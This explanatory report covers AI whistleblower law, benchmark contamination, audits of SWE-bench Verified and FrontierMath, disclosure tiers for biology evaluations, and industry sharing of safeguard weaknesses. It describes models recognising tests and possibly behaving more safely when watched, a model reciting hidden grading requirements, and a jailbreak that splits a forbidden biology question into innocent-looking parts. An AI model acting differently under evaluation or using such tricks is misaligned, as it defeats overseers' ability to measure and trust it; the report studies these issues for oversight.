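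Staff may also face limits on what they can publish while still employed. Brundage said he left OpenAI partly because of such constraints. He thought some were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but said they had become too much for him. According to Fortune (2024), the chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. As far as is known, neither case involved a secret that would have helped an attacker. Brundage also said he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, so the constraints mainly affected what the public could learn from him.

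### Whistleblower law

No single federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in the US. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Most state laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for a stronger federal law, name New York as the exception. California has since added protections for AI workers in SB 53, its law on the most capable models. Congress has several proposals before it.

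| Measure | Warnings it protects | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage; breaches of the law itself | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US Senate | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security; security weaknesses; breaches of federal law | Pending on 5 November 2026 |
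| Amendment to the annual defence bill | Nearly the same as the Senate bill | Defence bill unfinished on 1 December 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, US House | Its own whistleblower protections | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

SB 53's main weakness is its high threshold, because an employee who notices that a filter has failed can seldom estimate how many people might die as a result. The law also protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds the failure by chance has less protection than an evaluator who was looking for it.

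The Senate bill, which Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would drop the casualty threshold and require only a reasonable belief. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Contractors matter here because those using Anthropic's feedback platforms while the filters were off might have noticed.

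Under the bill, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), people could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. An employee punished for this could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay. That might not reassure a researcher paid largely in shares, unless a court also compensated for those. The employee would also have to show why the company punished them. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and alleged that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may judge for themselves how risky it is to object.

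In late September 2026, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. The House draft could reduce protection in California. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, for three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The final wording would determine whether this applies to SB 53's employment provisions. By November, Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors, was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

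### An unreported safeguard failure

Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer in California finds that the filter against requests about biological weapons did not run on one service for three months. The company has corrected the setting that caused the failure but has not told anyone outside and does not intend to. The evaluator knows the dates, the service, the cause, the filter's code and the content of several conversations the filter should have blocked.

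The evaluator has the most protection when reporting to a regulator. SB 53 protects a report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and a confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully prevent it. The company might argue that the danger ended when it corrected the setting. The evaluator could answer that someone may already have obtained dangerous help, or that the same fault may affect other services. If the company's silence also violated SB 53, the law protects the report on that ground too, and the evaluator does not have to argue about how many people could have died.

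Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who fears a danger but does not suspect a violation can't safely rely on this immunity. The sensible course is to ask a lawyer and to leave the code out of the first report. The regulator needs the dates, the service and the nature of the conversations to act, and can ask the company for the code later.

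Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill protects the evaluator if they disclose information to a new employer that competes with the old one. The evaluator may use general skill and experience, so they can advise their new colleagues to check that every filter runs on every service. That advice passes on most of the safety lesson. Saying that the former employer's filter failed would probably breach a confidentiality agreement, and describing how the filter works, even from memory, could disclose a trade secret.

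The new employer also has reasons not to ask. According to Axios, Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires. A cautious company might therefore tell new staff not to discuss their old employer's failures, and so miss useful warnings.

Telling the press is the riskiest choice for the evaluator. The trade-secret immunity does not cover it, and none of the other protections described here clearly does. The evaluator could say publicly that the company's safety checks are inadequate if they have not signed a valid non-disparagement agreement and reveal nothing confidential, but readers would have little reason to believe such a general complaint. Reporting the dates and the service would make the complaint credible but would also expose the evaluator to a lawsuit.

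### Trade secrets and the public's need to know

The case for keeping such matters confidential is strongest while the fault is unfixed, because attackers would learn where to look from a newspaper report. A company also needs to trust its staff with working code. If any employee could publish anything by calling it a safety concern, the company would give fewer people access, and safety staff would probably be among those it left out. Someone like Linwei Ding, who copied Google's chip files for his own start-up, might try to use such a right as a defence.

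These arguments are much weaker for the facts the public most needs. Customers can judge whether to rely on a safeguard if they know that it failed, for how long, what it was meant to prevent and whether the company has fixed it. The company can disclose all of this without releasing the filter's code or the conversations. After the fix, disclosure mainly embarrasses the company and loses it some business, and avoiding those harms does nothing to protect the public.

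A confidential report to a regulator avoids most of the conflict, so it is reasonable for the law to protect that route first. But the regulator may do nothing, as an inspector found after raising the Davis-Besse danger before the Three Mile Island accident. If a regulator ignores a report from an AI company's employee, SB 53 protects no further step, and the Senate bill protects only going to Congress. There is a good case for also protecting public disclosure once an authority has had a fixed time to respond, provided the employee reveals only that the failure exists, how serious it is and how it was handled. Companies could reasonably object that an employee may misjudge which details are harmless. A lawyer or an independent body could check the text before publication, though that check would also need a deadline.

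## Protecting evaluation methods and test materials, 2024 to 2026

For a regulator, judging a test result without seeing the test is much harder than learning that a filter failed without seeing its code. If a developer announces that its model scored 40 percent on a private test of biological knowledge, outsiders can't tell whether the questions were hard, whether the official answers were right, or whether a high score would mean the model is dangerous. Publishing the test would resolve much of this uncertainty, but it would risk contamination, since the questions could end up in the next model's training data.

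Test material can contaminate training data by accident. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), developers who collect training data from the web may pick up a test's files, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss its questions. The question-and-answer sets they use in later training may also resemble the test. Some developers may add test questions on purpose to raise a score. Deleting exact copies helps, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can remain and still lead a model to the answer.

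### How a leak changes a score

The effect of a leak depends on how many questions leaked and how the model answers them:

observed score = (1 − c)p + cq

Here c is the share of questions that leaked, p is the model's true score (what it would get if nothing had leaked), and q is its score on the leaked questions. The formula assumes the leaked questions are about as hard as the rest.

Suppose a fifth of the questions leaked and the true score is 40 percent, so c = 0.2 and p = 0.4. If the model answers every leaked question correctly, q = 1 and the observed score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 52 percent. If the developer has trained the model not to answer those questions, q = 0 and it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent. The leak shifts the score by c(q − p), which is 12 points up in the first case and 8 points down in the second.

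A leak can therefore make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. Developers want high scores on a mathematics test, but a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may let them release the model with fewer safeguards. They could easily get a misleadingly low score by accident. A team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might include published test questions among its examples, and the model might then refuse those questions while still answering similar unpublished ones.

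Knowing how much of a test leaked is not enough to correct the score. If a model scores 52 percent and a fifth of the questions leaked, its score on the unleaked questions could be anywhere from 40 percent, if it got all the leaked ones right, to 65 percent, if it got none right.

### Leaking a test on purpose

Two experiments in 2026 measured the effect by leaking tests deliberately. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on data containing MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, and varied the number of copies from zero to 3,162. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to almost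 zero, because the models had memorised the solutions without learning how to solve the problems.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, got a different result when rewording test tasks. Singh wrote 2,048 new groups of programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended on an arbitrary private fact that no model could work out. Singh then trained two versions of each model, one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, and could compare scores on the same task with and without the leak. Across two models and two programming languages, the leak raised scores by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points from about 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Paraphrasing the tasks left a gain of 3.21 to 10.31 points, and a deeper change to their structure left a gain of 2.80 to 5.60 points.

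The two results are compatible. A MATH solution can run to hundreds of words, and a small model that has memorised one may fail to reproduce it when the question changes. Singh's models had to memorise only which answer went with which label, and the rewording did not change the label. Auditors often reword a test to check for leaks. If the score does not drop, the model may be able to do the task, or it may have learned a short fact that still applies. Neither experiment gives a correction that auditors could apply to other tests. Schaeffer and colleagues used tiny models, with at most 344 million parameters, and Singh exposed models to every fact many times.

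### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a coding test that developers widely used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must write a fix without seeing the automated checks used to grade it. To build this version in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 older problems and kept 500. OpenAI forecasts progress in coding as part of its preparation for dangerous capabilities, so a misleading score could affect safety decisions as well as marketing.

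In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6 percent of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, including one that required a function name the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

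The faults gave contaminated models a larger advantage. A capable programmer who had never seen the problem would have to guess the function's name, but a model that had seen the original fix could reproduce it. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the checks required but the problem description did not, and correctly linked it to a later release of the software.

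OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and Gemini did so from the problem's identification number alone. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, but a separate model checked the worst cases for this, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

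This is strong evidence that all three models had seen part of the test. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems affected. The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that a good model tended to fail, where faults are likely to be most common. If the other 362 problems were sound and the 82 faulty ones were unsolvable without prior exposure, a model that hadn't seen the test could score at most about 84 percent, close to the best reported score of 80.9 percent.

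Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later audited that test too, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Both audits depended on people being able to read the problems and the checks, which is an advantage of a public test.

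### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for leaks in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model some solved examples and one new question from a test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Sometimes the model wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. The researchers counted a leak only if both the question and the reference answer matched in full.

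Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 percent of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of the problems. It also reproduced 80.1 percent of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A DeepSeek model reproduced 9.1 percent of HumanEval and 0.8 percent of GSM8K. When the researchers counted every answer to a leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. The DeepSeek model's average fell by about 1.5 points.

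ERNIE's fall in the ranking does not establish that it is the weakest of the four. Marking leaked questions wrong sets q to zero, which gives the lowest score the model could deserve, not an estimate of its ability. ERNIE's adjusted score on GSM8K was 17.21 percent, but only 19.9 percent of the questions were left for it to score on, so it answered about 86 percent of those correctly, close to its original 91 percent. It may be good at school mathematics, or it may also have seen the remaining questions without reciting them. The paper does establish that the test has leaked and that ERNIE's score on it is no longer informative.

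Scoring rules can leak, as test questions can. The researchers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. In nine of them, its output mentioned a requirement that appeared only in the hidden grading checks, compared with one for its predecessor. When asked to list its instructions for a music exercise, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden checks enforced, though the task did not specify any. These were ordinary choir ranges that it could have learned from a textbook, so this example is not conclusive. An earlier audit of a related model, Kimi K3.1, is more convincing because the model kept following a hidden rule after the auditors changed the task to contradict it.

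### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead when none of its questions has leaked, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use, based on the internal activity of six models. For all six, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore contains some information about the difference.

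That does not show that the models use the information. A probe might pick up a difference in format, such as the multiple-choice layout of many tests, that has no effect on how the model responds. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models. It distinguishes between whether a model detects a test, whether it is only reacting to the format, and whether detection changes how safely it behaves. The paper argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of these was measured.

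If a model behaves more safely during tests, keeping the questions secret won't help much, because the model may be reacting to their style. Scores on the whole set would then differ from scores in ordinary use, as if every question had leaked. Publishing a test's prompts and transcripts could make this worse by giving later models more examples of what a test looks like. Evaluators may therefore need to protect parts of their method that contain no answers.

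### Who could see FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that it had created and kept mostly private. No developer seemed to have seen the problems. OpenAI's o3 model then scored 25.2 percent, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write it did not know about the funding.

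Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms most of the complaint. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many contributors did not know about the arrangement, though the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling them that the sponsor was an AI company. Meyer (2025) covered the reaction in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

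Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the materials. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke it. However, a developer that never trains on a test can still use it to decide which version of a model to release or which kind of training data to buy, which can also raise the score.

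Epoch responded by preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get. If these held-out problems are as hard as the others, the gap between a model's scores on the two sets estimates the effect of the developer's access. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, it had only 28 of the 48 private problems, along with their solutions.

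| OpenAI model and tier | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, which is correct but only weakly reassuring. Models scored higher on the held-out Tier 4 problems. Having the solutions is unlikely to make a model worse, so those problems are probably easier or the models were lucky. There are only 20 of them, so each is worth five points. The 10-point gap in the easier tiers is in the direction that a leak would produce, but with 53 held-out problems it could easily be chance, and Epoch says that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. A better check would be to run other companies' models on both the held-out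 problems and those OpenAI could see. If OpenAI's models had a larger advantage over the others on the problems OpenAI could see, differences in difficulty would not explain it.

Keeping all but 12 FrontierMath problems private also gave outside mathematicians little chance to find errors early. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the second version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

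### What each protection fails to prevent

A private test set keeps questions off the web, but the tester still has to show them to the model. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so it had to send even the held-out problems to OpenAI's servers. Epoch did not send the solutions, but a developer that kept the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them. Protection therefore depends partly on the developer's promise not to store or use what the tester sends.

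A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a test put on every page of it. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), developers can exclude pages containing the string from their training data, and testers can check whether a model has learned the string, which would suggest that it trained on the test. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for such strings and password protection for published tests. But the string works only if developers look for it, and it doesn't help when someone copies a question into a blog post without the string or discusses the question in their own words.

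Test makers can also replace old questions with new ones. ExploitBench measures whether a model can take advantage of past software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that exposure to those flaws could affect scores, so the company built an internal version dated June to August 2026. Outsiders cannot check an internal test. New questions can't have been in older training data, but they take experts time to write and start to become outdated as soon as anyone uses them. They may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

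Secure hosting means running the test on a controlled computer system where users can submit a model or its answers but cannot copy the questions. In the strictest arrangement, the developer cannot see the questions and the tester cannot copy the model. Secure hosting prevents casual leaks and careless storage of the questions, but it does not stop a question writer from disclosing them or show whether they are any good. Scores also reveal information about the test, so a developer that submits 20 versions of a model and publishes the best result has fitted its choice to the test without seeing the questions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* mentions providers that gamed the rankings of public chatbot contests by testing several variants.

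Another approach is to ask questions that nobody has answered, so that there is no answer key to leak. The open problems section of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* uses unsolved mathematics, with programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch charges for access to these programs and, perhaps because of the earlier dispute, promises to offer it uniformly and give no one exclusive access. However, a problem is effectively used up once it is solved. The approach would also be a bad idea for dangerous biology, where a model that solved an open problem might create the hazard the test was meant to measure.

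### Taking a biology test apart

A second reason to keep biological tests secret is that the questions or the model's answers might help someone cause harm. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, which divides what developers learn from these tests into three tiers. Developers publish the first tier and share the second only with trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors. The third stays with those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency.

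Suppose a developer has 200 private multiple-choice questions. In each, the test-taker reads about a laboratory procedure that went wrong and picks the most likely cause. Twenty biologists answer them and average 50 percent. The developer decides in advance that a model scoring 50 percent or more will need stronger safeguards. Its new model scores 48 percent. The table lists the parts of this test. The Forum does not list answer keys, transcripts or decision thresholds separately, so their places in the last column are inferred from its other categories.

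| Part | Who needs it | What release would risk | Place in the Forum's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Testers, and experts who check that they measure the danger | Contamination; some may contain hazardous details | Private, but with one redacted example published |
| Answer key | Graders, and experts who look for errors | Contamination; answers might help someone fix a dangerous procedure | Private, with the questions |
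| Scoring rule | Anyone interpreting the score | Usually little, though a model could learn to satisfy it | Public, unless it describes abilities useful for misuse |
| Elicitation method | Other testers, and reviewers of a low score | May show how to get more dangerous help from the model | Trusted networks, with a general description public |
| Transcripts | Reviewers and incident investigators | May contain harmful answers or a way round a safeguard | Trusted networks or private, depending on content |
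| Human baseline | Everyone who relies on the result | Little | Public |
| Total score | Everyone who relies on the result | May draw attention to a capable, poorly protected model | Usually public |
| Decision threshold | Everyone who relies on the result | Little, though a developer could aim just below it | Public, with the overall risk level |

The mildly reassuring result of 48 percent could be wrong. Suppose that 40 of the questions had leaked into the examples the developer used to teach the model to refuse, and that the model refused all 40 and answered 96 of the other 160 correctly. Its score on the questions it tried would be 60 percent, well above the biologists' average, and the developer should have added the safeguards. Someone who saw only the total, the baseline and the threshold could not tell that this had happened.

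A reviewer with the transcripts would see the 40 refusals at once. The developer could also have published the number of refusals without releasing any of the conversations, and that number would not help an attacker. It could likewise have described how it checked for contamination and what it found without helping an attacker.

Experts disagreed most openly about the elicitation method, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Reviewers need to know what the testers did, because a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers hardly tried. But a detailed description could help a malicious user get better results from the same model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many experts wanted developers to publish these details, but too few agreed to put them in the public tier. It suggests that developers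 could publish the number of hours spent, or general principles such as the use of tools. For the laboratory test, a developer might say that two people spent 80 hours on prompts and gave the model a search tool. Readers could then judge whether the effort was serious, and specialists in the trusted network could read the prompts.

The answer key needs more checking than the tiers encourage. Experts wrote and reviewed SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, yet both had many faults. If a tenth of the answers in a biology key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 90 percent, and models near the threshold could fall below it. The key should stay private, so a few biologists from outside the team that wrote it would have to check it under a confidentiality agreement. The Forum allows developers to share private datasets with outside evaluators when the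 information affects a decision.

A threshold is only useful if the developer sets it before seeing the model's score. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging agreement among the Forum's members on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A developer that publishes its threshold in advance reveals almost nothing an attacker could use, and would find it harder to change the threshold later.

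Several of the tiers depend on what the test finds. For example, the Forum would normally name the model, but not if it had an unfixed weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. It would let developers share such a weakness more widely once they had fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Sharing it after a set time is hard to defend if the model is still in use and the weakness is still unfixed.

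### When hazard becomes an excuse

Critics can reasonably object that this gives developers a respectable reason to publish very little. A developer can refuse to share details by saying they are dangerous, and outsiders cannot check. The Forum's members are the companies that would be publishing less. The Forum also mixes commercial reasons with safety ones. It says the specific data used to make a model better at a biological test should stay private because of misuse, attention hazards and "proprietary concerns", and it would limit access to some methods simply because the developer owns the test.

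Some evidence suggests that hazard does not explain all the gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. These were among the most detailed reports available, and each included useful details that the others left out. If one company could safely publish a detail, its competitors need a more specific reason for withholding it than a general appeal to biological risk. They may sometimes have one, since their tests and results differed.

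The objection is also strongest when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because a description of the test then gives attackers little to exploit in that model. Some experts therefore argue that developers should publish more to support such a claim than they would after finding the ability, a view the Forum reports without adopting. This is a good argument for publishing the scoring rule, the elicitation effort and the error rates, but a weaker one for publishing the questions, which still need protection from contamination and may be hazardous on their own.

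If developers publish more after reassuring results, a sudden drop in detail would suggest that a model had crossed a threshold. They could partly avoid this by committing to publish the same basic facts whatever the result: the number of questions, the baseline, the threshold, the hours of elicitation, the refusals and the contamination checks. If they withheld anything else, they could state whether the reason was misuse, contamination or commercial value. An outside evaluator with access to the full results could then check whether the stated reason was true, which is much easier than judging whether the developer had published enough.

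## Sharing with other developers and outside evaluators, 2025 to 2026

During 2025 and 2026, the leading US developers set up voluntary arrangements to let outside evaluators see withheld material and to tell each other about safeguard weaknesses. Evaluators cannot check why a developer withheld something without seeing it, and a company's safety staff cannot use another company's findings unless someone tells them.

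Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its other members are Amazon and Meta. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information through the Forum about the most serious risks from advanced AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the Forum spent the previous year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers.

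### What the agreement covers

The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities of concern. Weaknesses include jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). Threats are attempts to access a model without permission or to manipulate it, so a member might share an attacker's identity or signs of an attack. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, or acting autonomously.

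This leaves out some knowledge that other developers need. Anthropic's switched-off filters would probably count as a weakness, but a safety method that didn't work fits none of the categories well. Neither does a near miss that happened because two teams each thought the other was responsible, even though the Forum itself argues that near misses should be shared through voluntary channels.

A company that receives information may use it only for nine purposes that the Frontier Model Forum lists, all related to safety or security. The table illustrates each purpose with a jailbreak that another member has found.

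| Permitted use | What the recipient might do with the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Work out which groups are using it |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train a model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if a customer uses it |
| Model evaluations | Add it to a red-teaming test |
| Safeguards | Adjust a filter to block it |
| Safety research | Study why it works |
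| Safety guidance development | Change the internal rules for approving a release |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Look for it in live traffic |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check the company's own products for the same flaw |

The Forum says its legal and technical systems also protect intellectual property and keep members within competition law, but its public statements don't explain how. The use limits are the most visible protection. If a jailbreak report reveals something about how a competitor's model works, the recipient isn't supposed to use it to build a better product.

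### From one company's test to another's filter

Suppose a red-teamer at one member company finds that the company's model will answer a biology question it is supposed to refuse if the user splits the question into several innocent-looking ones. The Forum has not published a step-by-step procedure for sharing such a finding, but its terms suggest roughly how the finding could reach a competitor.

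The red-teamer records the prompts, the model version and how often the trick worked. A colleague repeats the test, and the safety team starts on a fix. The company then has to decide when to tell the other companies. If it shares the prompts before finishing the fix, a leak would expose its own customers, but if it waits, their models stay vulnerable to the trick. It could reasonably describe the general technique at once and send the exact prompts after the fix.

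Before the report is sent, someone removes what the other safety teams don't need, such as customers' names, the filter's code and details of how the company trained the model. A lawyer might check that the report contains nothing about prices or release dates. It then goes through the Forum's confidential channel to the other members' safety staff, who try the trick on their own models. If the trick works, they can block it and search old conversations to see whether anyone has used it. They aren't allowed to give the report to their sales staff as evidence that a competitor's model is unsafe.

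Recipients could also help by reporting back. If the trick fails on one model, knowing why might help developers find a better repair for the others. The published terms do not require recipients to report back.

The use limits apply only to the recipient, so the company that made the discovery can still do what it likes with it. In June 2026, Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Even if Amazon had told Anthropic through the Forum, such limits would not have prevented Amazon's chief executive from mentioning the finding to White House officials.

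### What members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared all three kinds of information. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could be legitimate or harmful. In May it said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

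These claims are plausible, but the Forum has not said how many findings members shared or how many repairs followed, and no outside body has published a check. It is therefore unclear whether the improvements are substantial or whether members are mostly exchanging jailbreaks they were about to publish anyway. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published. The Forum could release a few totals without helping attackers, such as the number of findings, the typical delay before sharing and the proportion that worked on another member's model.

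Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* carries an April 2026 Bloomberg report that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment. According to an unnamed source, US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

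Besides the danger of copies without safeguards, the companies had a commercial reason to cooperate, since each was losing money to the same competitors. The episode is therefore good evidence that rivals can exchange sensitive information quickly, but weaker evidence that they would do so if only the public benefited.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Each company relaxed some of its models' outer safeguards to allow more direct testing, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

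A competitor is in some ways an ideal tester because it has the necessary skills, its own private tests, and no reason to overlook a fault. But it might exaggerate a fault, or go easy on the other company in the hope of similar treatment. The 2025 exercise also covered only models already on sale, so it came too late to affect the decision to release them.

### Why competitors share too little

Suppose a company that tells a competitor about a jailbreak loses 2 points, in staff time and competitive advantage, and the competitor gains 5. If two companies each share one jailbreak, both gain a net 3 points. If only one shares, it loses 2 and the other gains 5. Whatever the other company does, each is 2 points better off keeping quiet, so in a single exchange neither would share.

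Reciprocity can change this when the companies expect to deal with each other for years. A company that keeps quiet saves 2 points now, but if its competitor stops sharing in response, it gives up 3 points in every later exchange. The threat works only if the competitor notices, and companies usually can't see what others are withholding. A company could share its minor findings, hold back the most embarrassing one and still look cooperative. Reciprocity also works badly when one company has a much better red team than the rest, because that company would give far more than it received.

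With use limits, a company loses less by sharing a finding because the recipient isn't allowed to exploit it commercially. But these limits are hard to enforce, because an engineer who reads how a competitor got the best performance from a model in a dangerous-capability test can't forget it when working on a product. They also don't protect the company from embarrassment or lawsuits. Even if reciprocity worked perfectly between companies, they would still tend to share less than they should, because much of the harm from a jailbreak falls on people outside the exchange.

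Competition law adds some uncertainty. US law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing. Sharing a jailbreak is very different, but discussing release dates, or agreeing that nobody will launch a product until everyone has fixed a flaw, comes closer. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that companies needed clear guidance on what they could share under competition and export-control law. Meserole also wanted clarity about when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to government agencies.

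Uncertainty about competition law did not prevent more than a year of exchanges under the Forum's agreement, so the law is a poor excuse for withholding information about an ordinary safeguard flaw. It matters more for closer cooperation. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 OpenAI had been working with Google and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described a reported plan for a joint body modelled on FINRA, the US stockbroking industry's self-regulator. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. A federal agency supervises FINRA, and without similar supervision of the new body it would be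 harder to tell a safety rule from one that keeps out smaller competitors.

### Developers outside the Forum

The exchange covers only Forum members. Six of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by late 2025 are not members: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published a framework nor signed the 2024 international commitments to write one. If the jailbreak in the example also worked on a model from any of these companies, that company's safety staff would not receive the warning through the Forum's agreement.

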